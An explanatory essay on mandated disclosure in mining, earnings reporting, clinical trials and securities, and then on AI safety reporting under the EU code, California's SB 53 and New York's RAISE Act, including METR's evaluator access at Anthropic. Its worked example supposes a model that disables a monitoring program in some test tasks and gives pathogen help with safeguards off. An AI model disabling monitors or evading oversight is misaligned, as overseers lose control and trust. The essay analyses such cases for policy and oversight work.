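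A US law on mine safety is a test of whether fixed content matters when the facts are already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration publishes US mines' safety records online, including citations for violations and the injuries that operators report. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mine owners that report to the SEC have had to repeat much of this record in their financial reports. The required items, listed in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), include the number of orders for imminent danger and the dollar value of proposed penalties. Companies must also disclose certain orders separately on Form 8-K, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011).

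*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to disclose safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners didn't. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the team worked, reports that the requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* notes that the study covered 151 registered owners and measured citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections can't explain the fall in citations. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies gave up some output to improve safety.

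Investors reacted more strongly to information in a financial filing than to the same information on a government website. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order on an 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points more negative. Chicago Booth suggests that investors didn't know about the website or found its data hard to use. However, *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, a case study of one mining company, found no effect on the company's share price.

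A mining disaster is another possible explanation. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fall by 18% to 80% and productivity falls by 11%. Comparing registered owners with others removes this effect only if the disaster affected both groups equally. Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, so other listed companies may have felt more pressure to improve than unlisted ones.

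The law also leaves out mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Woody argues that safety rules should cover every mine, and that using financial reports for social purposes stretches the legal idea of material information. A registered company could improve its record by selling its most dangerous mine to a private owner, without making any miner safer.

Investors have also seemed to value fixed content in ordinary financial reports. In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules for listed companies to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen found in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* that the shares of the companies most affected gained about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Bushee and Leuz found in 2005 that a later extension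 to very small companies imposed significant costs on smaller firms but significantly benefited others.

Longer lists of required content can produce boilerplate, which is standard wording with little information about the company itself. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that US annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. New requirements explained most of the extra length, and three of 150 topics (fair values, internal controls and risk factors) accounted for nearly all of it. A company required to discuss its risks can list every one it can think of, which protects it from lawsuits, but readers can't tell from the list which risks are serious.

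### Reconciling custom earnings with official earnings

Regulation G, which took effect on March 28, 2003, lets US companies publish custom earnings but requires them to show how they got from the official figure to the custom one. Suppose a company's official earnings are 20 cents per share and its custom earnings are 25 cents. It has to itemize the 5-cent difference, perhaps as 3 cents for closing a factory and 2 cents for the gradual write-off of acquired assets. A reader who thinks the 2 cents is an ordinary cost can subtract it again to get 23 cents.

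Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures*, studied 2,138 companies from March 2000 to February 2005, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hsu's university. They found that companies excluded smaller amounts after the rule and were slightly less likely to use custom earnings to reach analysts' forecasts. But the rule discouraged useful custom figures as well as misleading ones, because companies also became less willing to exclude genuine one-off costs. Their published earnings therefore contained more items that wouldn't recur, and share prices responded less to earnings surprises.

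Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) examined whether the excluded costs were really one-off in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*. A one-off cost shouldn't predict lower income later, so they compared each quarter's exclusions with the company's operating income over the next four quarters, using 104,954 quarterly observations from 1998 to 2004. Each dollar of exclusions predicted 55 cents of expenses over the next year before mid-2001, but only 24 cents afterwards.

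This improvement is weaker evidence for Regulation G than it looks. Kolev and colleagues started their "after" period in mid-2001, when the SEC's concern was already public, so seven of that period's 13 quarters came before the rule took full effect. The SEC issued a formal warning in December 2001. In January 2002 it brought proceedings against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts over a misleading earnings release, and the company's shares fell by about 10% that day. The threat of enforcement may have mattered as much as the reconciliation requirement. Among the 2,126 companies with nearly complete data for the whole period, a dollar of exclusions predicted 29 cents of later expenses before the scrutiny and 22 cents after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Part of the improvement in the full sample may therefore come from a change in which companies the data covered.

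Better evidence that the scrutiny deterred misuse comes from 28 companies that had often published custom earnings and then stopped. Before they stopped, each dollar they excluded from those earnings predicted $1.71 of expenses over the next year, compared with 41 cents for other companies. The companies that stopped thus tended to be those with the least justification for their exclusions, although 28 is a small sample.

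Companies that kept reporting adjusted earnings seem to have adapted by relabeling costs. Kolev and colleagues separated "special items", which companies describe as unusual or non-recurring, from other exclusions. The other exclusions improved after the scrutiny, when each dollar predicted $1.07 of later expenses, down from $1.73. Special items got worse. In one version of the analysis, they had almost no connection with later income before the scrutiny, but each dollar predicted 20 cents of expenses afterwards. For example, a manager might include ordinary severance pay in the cost of a "restructuring". Readers would see the restructuring charge in the reconciliation but couldn't tell from it whether the cost was classified correctly.

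Ashby and colleagues recount that custom reporting soon recovered from the drop that followed Regulation G. In 2016 the SEC tightened its guidance and used comment letters to challenge aggressive figures, but the effects of this also partly faded. The costs that companies excluded from custom earnings became less predictive of later performance, but the link has since returned to nearly its 2016 level. Managers still publish custom earnings less often than they did before 2016, but the effect on analysts was smaller and more temporary. Regulation G doesn't govern analysts' own custom figures, so investors can still get a flattering number from analysts after the company stops publishing one.

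Regulation G fixes the official figure but lets each company define its own custom one. In a random sample of 550 quarterly reports, Ashby and colleagues found that more than a third excluded an item too unusual to fit a common category. A reconciliation between the two figures helps a reader understand one company, but comparing two companies still takes work. The rule also doesn't apply when a company publishes no custom figure. In Curtis and colleagues' study, some companies left a one-off gain in their earnings without clearly pointing it out, even after the rule took effect.

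### Registering trials before the results

Registration lets outsiders see what the researchers originally planned to measure, which neither fixed content nor reconciliation can do. Suppose a trial records ten independent outcomes and the drug affects none of them. If each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. Researchers who can choose their main outcome afterwards can report that one. If they registered a single main outcome in advance, the chance of a false success is 2.5%.

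*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only two (8%) did. All the later trials were registered on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

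Registration could have caused the fall by stopping researchers from switching to a more favorable main outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered main outcome. If their researchers had been free to promote that measure, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. The exact number depends on how many of the 12 also succeeded on their registered main outcome.

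Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. Harder comparisons can't explain the fall, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones tested the treatment against a placebo. Unpublished failures can't explain it either, because they would have made the later results look better. Improvements in ordinary heart care are a more plausible explanation, since patients who already receive better care have less to gain from a new treatment. The institute also became more involved in designing trials, and it may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

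A change in the outcomes measured doesn't explain the fall either. Ten of the 17 earlier successes were on measures such as blood pressure, body weight or artery width, which are generally easier to improve than rates of death or heart attack. But among the trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, seven of the 14 earlier ones succeeded, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

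The timing of registration is a bigger problem for the theory. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so researchers probably registered many of them after they had started. The researchers still had to name an outcome before publishing, but some could have learned something about the results first. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall.

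Large trials in general succeed more often than 8% of the time. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found that 33 of them (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome. Most large trials fail to show a benefit, but the contrast between 57% and 8% probably exaggerates the effect registration would have elsewhere.

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will see its results. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% met the deadline, and 64% had reported by the time of the study. The law allows fines of $10,000 or more a day, but regulators hadn't imposed any. The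 registry still lets doctors see that a registered trial is overdue, which they couldn't have learned about the missing antidepressant trials from the journals alone.

Compulsory publication can also discourage testing. Suppose a customer will buy an AI model if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5. The prior is 0.6, so the customer would buy the model untested. If the developer runs the test that 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass, and has to publish the result, it has a 34% chance of losing the sale, so it does better not to test. Now suppose the developer can hide a failure, and the customer thinks only a quarter of developers run the test. If the developer says nothing, the customer's belief falls only to 0.56, and the sale goes ahead. The developer can therefore test without risking the sale, and might find and fix a fault, although the customer would never hear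 of the failure. Regulators can also order the test, but only if they have thought of it.

### Telling all investors at once

Before October 2000, US companies could tell favored analysts and large investors important news before telling the public. Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure) banned this. A company that deliberately gives these people material information must now publish it at the same time, and one that does so by accident must publish it promptly.

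*Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010) examined share recommendations by analysts who had attended the same university as one of a company's senior managers. Before the regulation on selective disclosure, these ties were worth an extra return of 9.36% a year, but afterwards the advantage was close to zero. In the United Kingdom, where the rules didn't change, the advantage remained large throughout. This is good evidence that the well-connected analysts had been getting private information, not just choosing shares more skillfully, and that the regulation largely stopped it.

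It is less clear whether other investors then learned what favored analysts used to hear, since a company that can no longer speak privately may publish the information or keep it to itself. Kolev and colleagues cite an early study by Heflin and others that found some evidence of better information for investors. But Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, information, and the cost of capital*, concluded that the cost of raising money increased for small companies, especially if they had complex information to convey or if analysts stopped covering them. Other channels didn't make up for the lost private conversations. A large company can hold a public call that many analysts attend, but a small company with a complicated product may need to explain it at length to the few people willing to listen. As in the cheap-talk models, having to address everyone at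 once can keep a company honest or stop it from speaking frankly.

Regulation FD also covers only disclosures to investors and market professionals, not those to government agencies, customers or people who have agreed to keep the information confidential. A company can therefore give a safety regulator its full test results and say nothing about them to shareholders. If the rule were extended to regulators, companies might tell them less, because they would have to publish everything they told them.

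### Outside checks and their side effects

All of these rules depend on the accuracy of what companies report. Mine operators, for example, report injuries at their own mines. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of Accuracy and Completeness of Nonfatal Injury and Illness Reporting* (2013) found that the government's inspections and audits alone pointed to under-reporting of 5% to 9%. The evaluators found more under-reporting when they matched operators' reports with workers' compensation claims. An auditor who looks only at a company's records can miss an injury it never recorded, but the worker may have filed a claim. The evaluators recommended random audits as well as targeted ones, partly because the random audits would show where to target the rest.

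The findings also make the mine-safety study harder to interpret. If registered owners began to report fewer of their injuries, some of the 13% fall in injuries reflects underreporting. The 11% fall in citations is more reliable because inspectors issue them.

Auditors may also accept a flattering classification when the total is right. They check the special items in a company's annual accounts, but deciding whether a cost is unusual takes judgment. Moving an ordinary cost into special items raises custom earnings without changing the company's final profit. Kolev and colleagues cite research showing that auditors are less likely to insist on correcting errors that don't affect final profit.

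An inspection can even make a company behave worse if the company changes what it does in anticipation. *Auditing, Disclosure, and Verification in Decentralized Decision Problems* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2016) compares two ways a decision maker can learn what a predecessor knew. One is disclosure, which here means a message that can't be checked. The other is auditing, which reveals what the predecessor did but not directly what they knew.

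Suppose a company runs a pilot of a new product, and a regulator then sets a permanent limit on its use. Only the company knows θ, the level of use that would be best for society. The regulator wants both the level of use in the pilot and the permanent limit to equal θ, while the company wants both to equal θ + b. Each side's loss is the sum of the squared distances of the pilot level and the limit from its preferred level.

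If the regulator promises not to inspect the pilot, the company runs it at θ + b. The regulator loses b² on the pilot, plus V, the variance in θ that remains after it has heard the company's message. If the regulator does inspect, the company has a reason to run a bolder pilot, because heavy use suggests the product is safe. Suppose it runs the pilot at θ + s. A regulator that expects this subtracts s and sets the permanent limit at θ. The pilot is then s − b above the level the company wants, and the permanent limit is b below it. The company would gain by pushing the pilot further unless these two gaps are equal, so s = 2b. The regulator gets the permanent limit right but loses 4b² on the pilot.

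Inspection is therefore worthwhile only if V is greater than 3b². If the company's message conveys no information and V is 0.08, a regulator facing a bias of 0.1 loses 0.04 with inspection and 0.09 without it. If the bias is 0.2, the regulator loses 0.16 with inspection and 0.12 without it. When the two sides disagree strongly enough, the regulator does better by promising in advance not to inspect, and Anderlini and colleagues show that the company prefers this too.

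Auditing works much better when each side is biased only about its own decision. *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a manager who likes private jets while in charge but later, as a shareholder, wants successors to be frugal. If successors can inspect past spending, an extravagant manager would lead them to think the company can afford more, and they would overspend too. The manager's desire to spend and desire for frugal successors cancel out, so the manager spends what a shareholder would want and the successor learns what the company can afford.

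The regulator in the pilot example might avoid the problem by checking the test data instead of the company's conduct. But Anderlini and colleagues find that it will never check the data if it can decide at the time and checking costs even slightly more than inspecting the pilot. A company that expected a data check would run the pilot at θ + b, which would reveal θ, so the regulator would save money by inspecting the pilot instead. The company would anticipate this and exaggerate again.

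A law that made the data check compulsory would remove that choice, so the company would gain nothing from a bolder pilot. With a bias of 0.2, the regulator would lose 0.04 plus the cost of the check, instead of 0.12 or 0.16. Anderlini and colleagues don't include such a commitment in their model, but the result follows from the same payoffs. The law would work only with data that the company can't alter and an inspector who can understand them.

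## Reporting rules and outside checks for AI safety evidence

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report safety evidence, though developers still write most of the summaries that outsiders read. As of December 2026, the most detailed rules are an EU code of practice, a California law, and a New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers choose whether to sign the code, but the Act binds them either way. Under the code, three audiences each get a different document.

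The European Commission's AI Office gets the most safety evidence. A developer must give the office a Model Report by the time it puts one of the most capable models on the EU market. The report must include the model's evaluation results, its safeguards and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The developer can't redact the office's copy unless national security law requires it.

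Companies that build products on the model, known as downstream providers, get documentation of its capabilities, limitations and intended uses. The code's standard form for this documentation has no field for safety test results. The public gets a summary of the Model Report only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The developer can leave out from the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

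Under the AI Act, a developer that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when asked risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This penalty does not cover what the developer tells customers.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their wording. Their full duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Both acts cover only catastrophic risks, so they don't cover a chatbot's effect on a teenager, for example. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and if the model contributes in a particular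 way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, under a binding Act | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| What the public gets | A summary, where necessary | A summary, by the model's release | A summary, by the model's release |
| What officials get in confidence | The full Model Report, by the model's release | A summary of risks from internal use, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
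| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The public summary must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all this in a system card. The confidential filing covers only risks from the developer's own use of its models, for example in research. Neither state has to release these filings in response to public-records requests.

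A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither act requires an official to approve the redactions.

Both acts also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk to any audience. An advertisement or a remark to investors could therefore break the law as easily as a system card. The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

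Lawmakers weakened both acts before they took effect. According to the National Law Review, New York's original version prohibited developers from knowingly making misleading statements or omissions. The amended version covers only statements, though it no longer requires that the developer knew they were misleading. Leaving something out can still make a statement misleading, but saying nothing doesn't break this rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's maximum penalties used to be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's was also $10 million in an earlier draft, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

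For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. If officials catch one misleading statement in ten, the expected penalty is at most 0.02% of revenue. A developer with much to gain from a misleading statement would need another reason not to make one, such as the risk of a lawsuit under another law or the loss of its reputation.

California also protects whistleblowers, which may be a more important safeguard. Employees responsible for managing the most serious risks can take evidence to the attorney general if they reasonably believe it shows a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The developer can't forbid this by contract or retaliate against employees who do it. New York's amended act has no equivalent, although the original one did.

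### Federal rules

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior they find in testing (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. The FTC can act against deceptive safety claims, and may do so after its current investigation. Congress is considering bills that would require more disclosure.

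Several developers have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge covers who will check the evidence, so a developer could keep it without publishing any particular result.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

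### Ten evaluations, two bad results

Suppose a developer runs ten evaluations on a model it plans to release and use in its own research. Eight go well. In the ninth, with its safeguards switched off, the model gives usable help with making a pathogen in 20 of 50 attempts. In the tenth, it disables a monitoring program in 6 of 200 trial tasks on the company's internal systems. The developer prepares a confidential filing and a public summary. In the summary, it hopes to say only that it judges the risk of catastrophe to be low.

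| Rule | Who would learn of the pathogen result | Who would learn of the monitoring result | What the developer can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The AI Office | The AI Office | How much the public summary says about either |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The public, if the summary is detailed enough | State officials, and perhaps the public, if the summaries are detailed enough | Which tests belong to its formal assessment, and how to summarize them |
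| Federal law | Nobody, in general | Nobody, in general | Whether to report either |

Among these rules, only the EU code would give officials both results in full. Even there, the random examples are more likely to reveal common failures than rare ones. Five random examples have a 92% chance of including at least one usable answer about the pathogen, but only a 14% chance of including a task in which the model switched off the monitor. The AI Office would learn of the rarer failure mainly from the developer's own figures, and downstream providers might not learn of either failure.

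Under the state laws, the confidential filing could contain less information about the pathogen than the system card. The danger comes from what outsiders might do with the model, so it falls outside a filing about internal use. State officials would then have to rely on the same public summary as everyone else.

That summary has to cover the "results" of the developer's assessments, but neither act specifies how detailed it must be. If "assessment" means the whole exercise, the developer can argue that the result is its conclusion that risk is low. If each evaluation counts as an assessment, the developer has to summarize both bad results. The developer also writes the framework that determines which assessments it must carry out, so it might describe the tenth evaluation as exploratory research and leave it out.

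The ban on misleading statements narrows these choices. If two of ten evaluations raised concerns, "All ten evaluations went well" is false, and "Eight evaluations raised no concerns" is true but misleads anyone who assumes that there were only eight. "We judge the risk of a catastrophe to be low" is much harder to challenge, because the developer may honestly and reasonably believe that its safeguards would stop people from getting help with a pathogen.

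The redaction rule doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to text that the developer removes from a published document. A developer that blacks out a paragraph on the monitoring test has to describe what kind of material is missing and why, but if it writes a summary without that paragraph, readers get no sign of the omission. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to write short summaries.

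Incident reporting wouldn't reveal either result. Both states require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If the model switched off the monitor during ordinary work, the developer might have to report it to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. The public would then see only anonymous, aggregated information in the states' annual reports, so customers couldn't tell which developer's model had failed.

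None of these rules requires a developer to register its evaluations before running them, as sponsors of many medical trials must do with their trials. If the developer ran an eleventh evaluation and left it out of both documents, an official would have no list of registered evaluations to check them against.

### Templates for reporting results

A reporting template can reduce a developer's freedom to choose a flattering summary. The most specific proposal is STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. STREAM asks developers to explain what threat each test concerns, how testers built and graded it, which version of the model they used and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities. It also asks developers to report scores with their uncertainty,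 compare them with human performance and explain how the results led to their conclusion.

To follow STREAM, the developer in the example would have to report a 40% success rate, with a 95% range of about 28% to 54%. Readers could then compare that rate with a human baseline. A 40% rate is much more alarming if novices with a search engine succeed 5% of the time than if they succeed 35% of the time. But STREAM is voluntary and concerns how to report a test, so it can't make developers disclose tests they have kept secret. It also doesn't cover the monitoring test, because that test isn't about chemistry or biology.

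Developers can also report each dangerous-capability test twice, once with the model's safeguards switched off and once with them on. Suppose the safeguards reduce the number of usable answers about a pathogen from 20 in 50 to 2 in 50. The result with safeguards on is the better guide to what an ordinary user can get. The result with them off shows what a thief who stole the model might get, and the gap between the two shows how much depends on the safeguards. Publishing only the lower figure could make a dangerous model with good filters look the same as a harmless one, while publishing only the higher figure would exaggerate the risk from ordinary users.

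Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, has drafted recommendations for a broader audience. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both have professional ties to the coalition, say the draft is meant to help companies decide which AI risks, effects and opportunities to include in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. They want companies to report on a predictable schedule, using the same methods every year and formats that readers can compare. They also argue that investors learn more from where a company's main risks lie, and who is responsible for them, than from a list of its programs. These principles would help an investor compare developers, but they don't specify how to report a failed pathogen test, and the developer would still have to decide whether the result was material.

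In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss the models that developers use in their own research and engineering. They point out that SB 53 and the EU code both touch on internal use but don't specify what developers should disclose about it. Their disclosure template covers capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a developer would report how long its models work without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested a model's ability to consistently fool its monitors.

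This last item comes closest to revealing the monitoring result, but Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only high-level or redacted summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. The developer might therefore tell the public that it had "stress-tested" its monitors and give the figure of 6 in 200 only to the regulator. The proposal is firmer on benchmark scores, which developers would report after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. This would make it harder for them to wait for a good result.

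*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder to reconcile openness with the need to protect hazardous and commercially sensitive information. The ladder is part of a wider code for safety research, which also includes a procedure for deciding disputes about hazardous information and seven measures against gaming. For the pathogen test, a ladder could separate facts that a developer often withholds together. The public might see the success rate, while a regulator would also see the prompts. This helps only if each level requires a minimum disclosure that the developer can't reduce.

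Navaie's code is meant to make claims easier to audit, not to certify that a system is safe. A template can standardize what a developer discloses, but it can't establish whether the disclosures are true. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim.

### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside evaluator can look for results that a template would miss. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information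 would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

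METR could still disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In Dye's model, a developer can hide a bad result as long as its audience isn't sure the result exists, and METR's notice removes that doubt. But readers still can't assume the hidden evidence is bad news about safety, because Anthropic would also want to hide a research method from its competitors.

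The arrangement has already revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told an evaluator, METR, which read the private version of its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions describe the effect of AI on the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

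Both versions can be true, but a reader of the public one would probably be more certain that the figure was below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because METR had the right to publish, the public could learn about a doubt that Anthropic's public wording had made less visible.

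METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic publicly, finding in a review of the February risk report that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. It later published an updated review alongside the original, with a list of the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. But omissions are harder to check than redactions, as with the state laws, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave other non-public evidence out of the report altogether.

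Outside evaluation doesn't always require such heavy redaction. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. But the pilot concerned the risk of AI agents causing harm inside a company, and developers may be more willing to reveal evidence about that than about how quickly their research is advancing.

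In the ten-evaluation case, a team with employee-like access could find both bad results and possibly the unreported eleventh evaluation. A developer with the redaction rights Anthropic had in November could remove the figures of 20 in 50 and 6 in 200, but the team could still publish its judgment of the risk and disclose that the judgment depended on redacted evidence. Access doesn't guarantee that the team would know where to look. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

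### What confidentiality has to protect

The clearest reason for secrecy is that some details are hazardous. That justifies withholding the prompts and answers from the pathogen test, but not the figure of 20 in 50. The figure might encourage an attacker to try the model, but the success rate with safeguards on would matter more to them, and the developer often publishes such rates when they are low.

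Trade secrets justify withholding other facts, such as how a developer splits its computing power between research and customers, which could reveal its plans. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a normalized figure instead. They also suggest telling regulators first how internal and public models are related, then telling the public after a short delay. The number of failed safety tests seems less likely to help a competitor build a better model. Disclosing it would mainly damage the developer's reputation, and neither state law recognizes reputational harm as a reason for redaction.

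A stronger argument for confidentiality is that employees may write more frankly to a regulator if journalists and opposing lawyers won't see the document. Compulsory publication can also discourage testing, but allowing a delay can reduce this effect. Suppose an optional evaluation has a 20% chance of going badly, and the chance to find and fix faults is worth 1.5 units to the developer on average. If the developer must publish a failure immediately and loses 10 units by doing so, its expected loss is 2 and it skips the test. If it can fix the fault before publishing, and that halves the loss, its expected loss is 1 and it runs the test. Candor may therefore require a delay, but that isn't an argument for permanent secrecy.

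Confidentiality also leaves customers and the public dependent on officials who may not act. An official who reads about the monitoring result can question the developer or pass the filing to another agency, but neither state law gives the office a general duty to warn customers. Someone who buys the model may assume that the state has seen the evidence and found it acceptable, when it has only received a summary.

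The reasons for secrecy mostly apply to how a test works, so a stricter rule could require a public summary that lists every evaluation, its outcome and the reason for withholding any details. Developers could have a limited delay for reporting faults they are still fixing. The RAISE Act authorizes New York's regulator to consider additional reporting and publication rules, which could include this one. The developer in the example would then have to publish that two of its ten evaluations had gone badly. But it could still combine several tests into one "evaluation" or set an easy pass mark, unless the regulator defined in advance what counts as an evaluation and as a pass.
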